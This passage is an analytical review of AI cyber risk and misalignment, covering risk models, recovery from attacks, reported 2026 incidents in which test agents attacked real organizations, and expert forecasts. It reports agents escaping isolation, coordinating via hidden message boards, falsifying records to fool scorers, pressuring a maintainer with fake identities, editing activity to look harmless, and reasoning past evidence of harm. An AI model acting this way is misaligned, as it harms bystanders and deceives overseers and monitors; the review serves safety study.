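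The weakest part of the study is the experts' input. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models playing the part of experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models and the humans gave similar probabilities but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers. The models often predicted much smaller increases than the humans, and the gap in estimated total risk widened for more capable AI. If the humans were right, the study underestimates how much AI helps attackers, especially with systems stronger than those of 2025. But the humans also disagreed widely among themselves about these quantities.

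Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The model is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Someone who thinks the total is too high has to say whether they expect fewer attackers, fewer attempts, a lower chance of success or less damage, and evidence can often settle that narrower question.

### What would be missing for goal misalignment

The method suits misuse because past attacks on computers provide base rates. Later evidence can also contradict its predictions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly totals stay flat, its makers know that something is wrong. Such checks are still difficult because there is little data on harm that investigators can trace to AI.

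That companion paper is meant to cover loss of control too. Its formula would still apply, but most of the numbers would have no supporting evidence.

| Quantity | Evidence for criminal hacking | Problem for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Police and security firms track criminal groups | Nobody knows how many AI systems, if any, have a dangerous hidden goal |
| Attempts per year | Companies record attacks on their networks | A patient system may make no attempt until it expects to win |
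| Chance of success | Past attacks and tests of hacking skill | Nothing comparable has happened, and the chance depends on how people would respond |
| Damage per success | Insurance claims and company accounts | The loss might be permanent, with no agreed way to price it |

There would also be no baseline. SaferAI can ask how much damage hackers did before they had AI, but loss of control of AI cannot happen without AI. Treating each attempt as separate would also be a poor fit, because copies of one model have the same training and may share the same hidden goal, whereas criminals make their own plans. If a thousand copies all act in the same week, the right number of attempts is closer to one than to a thousand.

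Experts could still guess each quantity, and writing the guesses down would show where the experts disagree. But the simulation would then turn those guesses into a distribution that looks precise, and no number of ordinary years could show that it was wrong.

These gaps concern the extreme case. The method should work well for everyday misalignment, which happens often enough to measure. A company could estimate its losses by multiplying the number of tasks it gives its coding agents by the share in which they cheat and the average cost of a hidden bug. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method covers harms that spread through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market. That seems to exclude the slow accumulation of crises that Kasirzadeh describes.

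So the estimates for hacking are better than those for loss of control. This makes it easier to choose among projects that reduce hacking, but it is no reason to think hacking is the bigger danger.

### Does the ceiling hold?

The dispute over whether cyber harm is bounded is about the worst year, which a base rate for typical years doesn't describe. A model of average damage can therefore mislead even if its average is right. In another invented case, 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing a million dollars to hackers, so the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year. If the attacks are unrelated, the yearly total will almost never exceed 25 million. But if all 1,000 companies rely on the same software, and attackers break it once in a hundred years, the companies lose a billion dollars in that year, even though the expected loss is still 10 million a year.

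PHP is one of many software components that much of the economy relies on. Errors in such components can do great damage even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals.

Attacks on infrastructure are the other main reason to expect the maximum damage to be higher, since people can die if electricity or water fails for long enough. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* argues that AI may soon let groups without state backing carry out sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Governments can deter other governments by threatening to retaliate, but such threats work less well against a group with no territory.

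Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, attribute the danger to states, which could deploy military agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human involvement. In their view, states will want these agents because the ability to threaten electricity, fuel and water gives them power over their rivals. A small state that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that strikes back automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. These pressures push states to deploy the agents before they finish testing them.

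The danger then comes from losing control of one. Dubber and Lazar compare a robot tank that goes rogue to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A software agent has no such limit, and could copy itself across many networks and keep attacking the infrastructure it was built to attack. It could do this without being superintelligent or having any goal other than the one its makers gave it. This scenario, like that of the criminal who releases a hacking agent and cannot recall it, is a concern for both sides of the debate.

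Dubber and Lazar cite AI tools that can help with each of seven stages of a cyberattack, from gathering information to the final damage. They admit that in 2025 nobody had reliably combined these tools into one autonomous agent, and that the last stage, in which an agent decides what to do inside a network, was the weakest. This part of their case now looks stronger. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, and AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems during tests.

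The step from a runaway agent to a catastrophe has less support. In their main example, a state tells an agent to disrupt an election, and the agent wipes the voter register and its backups eight days before the vote. That would be a national crisis, but the country could postpone the election and rebuild the register. They also don't fully address the limits on an agent's ability to copy itself. A highly capable model needs expensive chips that most hacked computers lack, so such an agent would have to take over data centres, pay for computing power, or make do with smaller models.

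Dubber and Lazar call the risk catastrophic in the legal scholar Richard Posner's sense, meaning an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses. Posner's example from the lower end of the scale is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. The affected societies recovered. So even if Dubber and Lazar are right, a runaway cyber agent might fail only one of the two conditions for a bounded risk. Nobody could set a firm upper limit on the damage, but people could probably recover from it.

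The evidence for recovery from smaller events is good. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. After the CrowdStrike outage, the company reported that more than 97 percent of the affected computers were running again within a week. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya did about 10 billion dollars of damage by the US government's estimate, and the companies it hit rebuilt their networks and continued operating. The internet company Cloudflare was blocking attack traffic aimed at the PHP flaws for its customers within hours.

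Victims of cyberattacks often recover. Most attacks destroy data rather than machines, so a victim with good backups can start again. Criminals who want a ransom need victims who can still pay. Defenders in unaffected places can also study an attack, write a fix and send it everywhere, and AI should help them do this faster.

All of these recoveries took place while other essential systems still worked. The Ukrainian engineers had fuel for their vans and substations they could operate by hand. An attack on the power, telephone and payment systems of several countries at once might leave no outside help. Some code also damages equipment, as Stuxnet did, and a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. An AI agent that had escaped its makers' control would also lack a criminal's reason to stop.

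The record therefore gives good grounds for expecting society to recover from the kinds of attack it has already seen, but no reliable maximum for the damage from other kinds. Calling cyber risk bounded relies partly on a judgement about how well engineers could restart several broken systems together. That judgement would be safer if governments adopted Dubber and Lazar's proposals to keep such agents away from rogue groups, research ways of disabling one that escapes, and pay for backups that work without computers. For example, a water company that keeps its manual valves, and staff who know how to turn them, limits the damage from any attacker, whether a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system that nobody controls.

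## Incidents of 2026 in which both risks appeared together

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked computers or people unconnected to the tests. The attacks caused ordinary cyber harms, such as stolen passwords and copied data. But nobody had asked the agents to attack, so the cause was goal misalignment rather than misuse.

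### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. It intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents.

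According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that a shared server OpenAI provided for installing software also let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

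Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up a message board, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the record of their work, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

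The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to risk failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined it, although they recognized it was out of bounds. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

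Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case they saw, the falsifications were meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. This is a little reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm and four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents. Defense One (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's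 tools, safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they used a Chinese model instead.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. During training in late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. The leaders who responded to a server failure in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents had built another by July 8.

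OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. Messages between agents that were supposed to work alone also became more common. OpenAI believes the agents learned this from other training that had encouraged them to work together.

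The outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, could not check this explanation because their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their account of what the agents were trying to do is therefore independent, but only OpenAI has explained how training made the agents do it.

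### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

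An outside firm, Irregular, had built all four tests. In each one, a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and find a flag. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took passwords and user data, and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
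| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used stolen passwords to enter a security company's database | Decided that it was in a simulation after all, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this case in depth by September |

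The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

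Anthropic's experiments gave it good reason to change its mind. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and gave the model clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but was less likely to do so while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it describes the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm as reckless.

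The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because the model continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic reran parts of its transcript.

Biased reasoning also makes a model harder to monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system that reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to classify the target as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

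Anthropic stresses that in these four incidents each model worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

### The UK institute's test

On July 28, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been testing seven models on hacking challenges in simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

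AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so they didn't have to escape from anything. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages and accounts for other agents doing the same test, and later agents found and used them.

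Anthropic found that its models neither hid their actions nor worked together in its own four incidents, but this finding does not hold for Mythos 5 in general.

AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. It blames the behaviour partly on its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

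### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 might have attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was fictional. AISI's researchers tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from this summary while another AI system simulated the outside world. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

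About four of the 16 statements of evidence were enough for Mythos 5 to usually answer, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every observed run, even when given all 16.

An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Of the seven models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

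Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish its task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

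The replay has weaknesses. Its outside world was simulated, so a model that detected this could continue without hurting anyone. In at least one run, Mythos 5 noticed that its edited summary contradicted itself. Users normally put a ban in their instructions rather than in an agent's notes, and it might work better there. But Anthropic's separate experiments on a different incident also found that evidence of a real target changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Together, the replay and these experiments make it unlikely that Mythos 5 acted as it did simply because it lacked information.

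### Bad goals or bad locks

Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as an alignment failure that will get worse as models become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this view, later agents will learn to hide their reasoning, so people will have less warning while the possible damage increases.

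Many security practitioners see the incidents as cases of companies neglecting basic precautions. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a failure of containment, and that principles the industry has relied on for three decades still determine the outcome. The software developer Simon Willison found the UK incident "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes a clash between the two fields that is also about who gets to decide whether AI is safe.

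Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who had previously argued that AI is a "normal technology", look for a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They call the incidents "primarily a security story". In their view, a rogue agent is not catastrophic in itself, because it can do harm only in particular ways, and people can prepare for each one. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it on their own.

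They nevertheless want urgent action to prevent loss of control. They would rather spend extra money on AI control, meaning measures that limit and monitor agents whatever their goals, than on alignment. Unlike many security practitioners, they don't think old methods will be enough, because controlling more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

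Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They think the incidents support another of their earlier claims, that rogue behaviour becomes visible while agents are still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm.

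Bruce Schneier makes a different argument in CyberScoop's *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), adapted from a speech he gave in August. He thinks AI systems can do great damage by doing what people ask. People never state every condition on a request, because they expect the listener to understand the context. Someone fetching a colleague's coffee knows not to snatch a cup from a stranger. An AI system may lack that understanding, and may satisfy the request in a way nobody would want. Schneier expects this to happen with tax law and financial regulation as well as software, and worries that people might never notice.

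Schneier's argument supports the idea that misalignment can be serious even if no system ever seeks power. It also blurs the difference between doing what people ask and pursuing an unintended goal. An agent that retrieves a flag by robbing a stranger has followed the wording of its task but has not done what its developers wanted.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kapoor and Narayanan read the essay as reflecting a concern that safety work is falling behind AI's capabilities. Anthropic similarly says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" because safety and security researchers need time to catch up. If the incidents came only from neglected precautions, companies could fix them without slowing down, so this case for pacing depends on at least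 one hard problem that ordinary precautions don't solve. Kapoor and Narayanan also write of pacing the frontier, but they mean a different policy that relies largely on standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

### Testing the explanations

If neglected precautions are the main problem, we should expect break-ins to become rare once companies isolate and monitor their tests, even if the models don't change. If alignment is the main problem, we should expect agents to keep trying to break in, and more capable agents to defeat more of the precautions. Both predictions could come true for a while, so counting successful break-ins cannot settle the dispute, and attempts are better evidence about alignment.

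The incidents at Anthropic and AISI fit the security explanation well, since the agents used an open internet connection. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. The Hugging Face case fits less well. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but they got out through previously unknown flaws and were back within days of the repairs. Still, OpenAI overlooked visible signs for weeks, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented the attack.

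Precautions can't explain why some models attack much more often than others in the same circumstances. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also noted the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not trying.

| Company | Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping short |
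|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
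| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Results from OpenAI's models support the prediction that the problem grows with capability. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, so the lack of attacks is weak evidence of restraint. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often.

In Anthropic's models, by contrast, the rate rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 but then fell almost to zero in later models, which suggests that better training can reduce the problem. Anthropic has some evidence for this, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

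Both trends could be misleading. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the test was about alignment in only 2 percent of runs. The later Anthropic models suspected this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognized the test. In Anthropic's own replica of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought real people were at risk.

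The evidence is also mixed for Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that rogue behaviour shows itself early. All of these incidents came to light before they did grave damage. But Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August, and OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. An attack that investigators could reconstruct only after it had done lasting damage would be strong evidence against the claim.

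The replay supports Schneier's argument but also complicates it. An explicit ban stopped most attacks, as expected if the original instructions had left something out. But most people who knew that their target was a real bystander wouldn't need the ban, so Mythos 5 lacked more than a fact about its situation. None of the incidents here tests Schneier's prediction about tax and finance, because they all involved hacking.

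The evidence so far favours a combination of the two main explanations, that poor precautions let the agents reach outsiders and that the agents' own tendencies made them attack once they could. Isolation and live monitoring are probably the quickest way to prevent a repeat. They are less effective for agents that people deploy on the open internet, because the developer can't simply close the connection.

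OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access because these might be useful to the group. This resembles the instrumental convergence that Bostrom predicted, but it falls well short of the lasting bid for power feared in the long run. The agents' goal still came from a test, and the attack on Hugging Face faded partly because many of their runs ended. However, the message board let some agents continue what others had started, so a plan could outlast the agent that began it.

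### Why the cases give no rate

Agents acted out of bounds in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8 percent, and in 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, mostly because the conditions differed. AISI gave every agent open internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic reviewed any run in which a model could have reached the internet. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will attack someone in ordinary use.

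All of these agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards reduced or removed. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI told Defense One that its models can be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they run with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. But if people use a model a hundred times as often as its testers do, a hundredfold lower rate still produces the same number of incidents.

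The known cases may also be a small part of the total. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching for them, and its first search missed one. By mid-September, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite further cases involving OpenAI's agents, including an attack on a public software repository. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents with models from Meta and Google. Companies that haven't searched their records have nothing to disclose, so a rise in reported incidents could reflect more searching rather than more misbehaviour.

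The incidents are not independent. Irregular built all four tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, Mythos 5 caused one of those incidents and most of AISI's, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another. Counting each agent or run separately would make the evidence look much broader than it is.

A few cases with limited damage also cannot show how bad the worst case could be. These agents were pursuing flags and test scores, and people were able to stop them or repair the damage. The cases are consistent both with future incidents staying small and with a more capable agent doing much greater harm.

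## What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers have asked people with relevant knowledge to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, because neither theory nor the incidents of 2026 provide one. Most surveys cover AI as a whole. One study used the same scale for misalignment and for weapons and cyberattacks, which is the closest anyone has come to comparing them directly.

### A panel that rated both risks

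For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks from the MIT database. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. In the later rounds, they saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers.

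If organizations and governments carry on as usual, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks an average 21 percent chance of becoming catastrophic, and misalignment about 17 percent. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figures fall to 12 and 9 percent.

The difference between 21 and 17 percent is too small to support a ranking, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, includes the misalignment estimate. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 125 for misalignment. The two averages therefore partly reflect different people, who may have chosen their subjects because those subjects worried them.

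The 21 percent also covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and weapons that choose their own targets, so nobody can tell how much of it comes from cyberattacks. Some of the fear of misalignment may be counted under the overlapping category of "dangerous capabilities", which had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, at 21.5 percent.

Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49, and misalignment was outside the top five. But this average is a poor guide to expected loss. Level 3 covers losses of $1 million to $100 million, level 4 covers $100 million to $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a step up the scale can mean a hundred times the damage but adds only one point. A risk that is certain to reach level 4 scores 4, with an expected loss of at most $10 billion, while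 a risk that is equally likely to be negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5) scores only 3, with an expected loss of at least $50 billion.

The experts ranked false information in the top five with a score of 3.44, but gave it only a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe, less than they gave misalignment. They apparently expected false information to do steady, moderate harm, and thought misalignment was more likely to do either very little harm or a great deal.

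All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent. Misalignment was again outside the top five. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), a trade-press article, puts misalignment's share at 18 percent. That figure is plausible because it is below the fifth-ranked risk's 21.6 percent, but the article wrongly names fraud and scams as the most common concern.

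The estimates of how much mitigation would help are more relevant to dividing a budget. The experts expected pragmatic efforts to reduce the chance of catastrophe by a little over two fifths for weapons and cyberattacks, and by nearly half for misalignment. This is evidence against the common view that misalignment risk is much harder to reduce, but it is weak because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague and each expert may have imagined different measures. They also didn't ask the experts which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

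### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's top level covers more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, as well as harms without a price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. It has no upper limit, so an expert who expects a cyberattack to cost 150 billion dollars and one who expects human extinction both assign their points to this level.

If hacking and misalignment each had a 10 percent chance of reaching the top level, the study would report the same figure for both, even if every hacking catastrophe cost 200 billion dollars and one in a hundred misalignment catastrophes killed everyone. People who give priority to misalignment mostly do so because of that one case in a hundred, which the study can't distinguish from other catastrophes.

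The thresholds don't match each other either. The US government is willing to spend about 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. At that rate, preventing a million deaths is worth 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times the financial threshold. A risk that mainly causes financial losses can therefore reach the top level far more easily than one that mainly causes deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, then raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. NotPetya, which caused about 10 billion dollars in damage, would only just fit within the level below catastrophic.

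Forecasts are sensitive to the death toll specified in the question. In earlier forecasting tournaments, when the threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million, the probability estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

Five years is also a short time to judge a risk that people fear mainly for the long run. The last round ended before Mythos Preview and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the experts had not seen the jump in hacking skill or the incidents in which misaligned agents used it.

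The experts' written comments on misalignment differed widely. One expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let them carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Others thought the danger implausible because they believed AI has no goals of its own. According to Saeri and colleagues, experts disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe from risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment, than from risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. Few of them may therefore hold a view close to the 17 percent average.

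### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey wave, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the median member of the public said 35 percent.

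Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An infrastructure error can happen without a criminal or an unintended goal, since a system may simply work badly. A single train crash could meet the threshold, so we can infer very little about the worst cases from the 62 percent figure.

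This forecast provides a check on the Delphi study. The experts in this forecast gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi experts' 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, even though this forecast covers every kind of AI-driven event and has a lower death threshold.

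The two panels may disagree less than this suggests, because the Delphi study counts intangible harms and reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the Delphi experts were probably more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard under which estimates of 2 percent and 20 percent would count as consistent.

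The panel also made forecasts for two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, which today would be over 800 million.

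| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

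The forecasts in the upper half of the table cover both misuse and misalignment. Both a plague that terrorists design with AI's help and a rogue superintelligence would count, so people who prioritize either risk can cite the 10 percent figure. Some forecasters thought AI would become so involved in everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, and on that view even a nuclear war might count. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, but the experts weren't asked how that share divides between misuse and misalignment.

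Many forecasters expected deception to drive the losses, through faked voices and videos or messages written for one victim, so the lower half is not quite about software vulnerabilities either. A software patch doesn't help someone who has sent money to a scammer posing as their grandson. The figures also exclude losses that victims don't report and any others outside the FBI's records.

The cybercrime forecasts look low compared with recent growth. Reported losses roughly doubled in three years, from 10.3 billion dollars in 2022 to nearly 21 billion in 2025. At that rate they would reach about 87 billion in 2031. The median forecast is well below this even in the rapid-progress scenario, although the experts gave a one in four chance of 93 billion or more in that scenario. Perhaps they expect defenders to catch up, but forecasters who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers.

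### Asking about extinction directly

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the outcome that people who worry about misalignment fear most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent.

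People quote either the median or the mean, whichever suits them, and both are correct. If nine researchers say 2 percent and a tenth says 90, the median is 2 and the mean is almost 11. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives weight to a worried minority. The question specified no date or cause, so a human dictator using obedient AI to wipe out everyone else would count as much as an AI with the wrong goal doing so. The answers are also three years old, from a time when AI agents could do very little on their own.

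Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to the audience of a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the book he wrote with Yudkowsky at the event, which lasted about an hour. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. Afterwards, it was between 60 and 80 percent.

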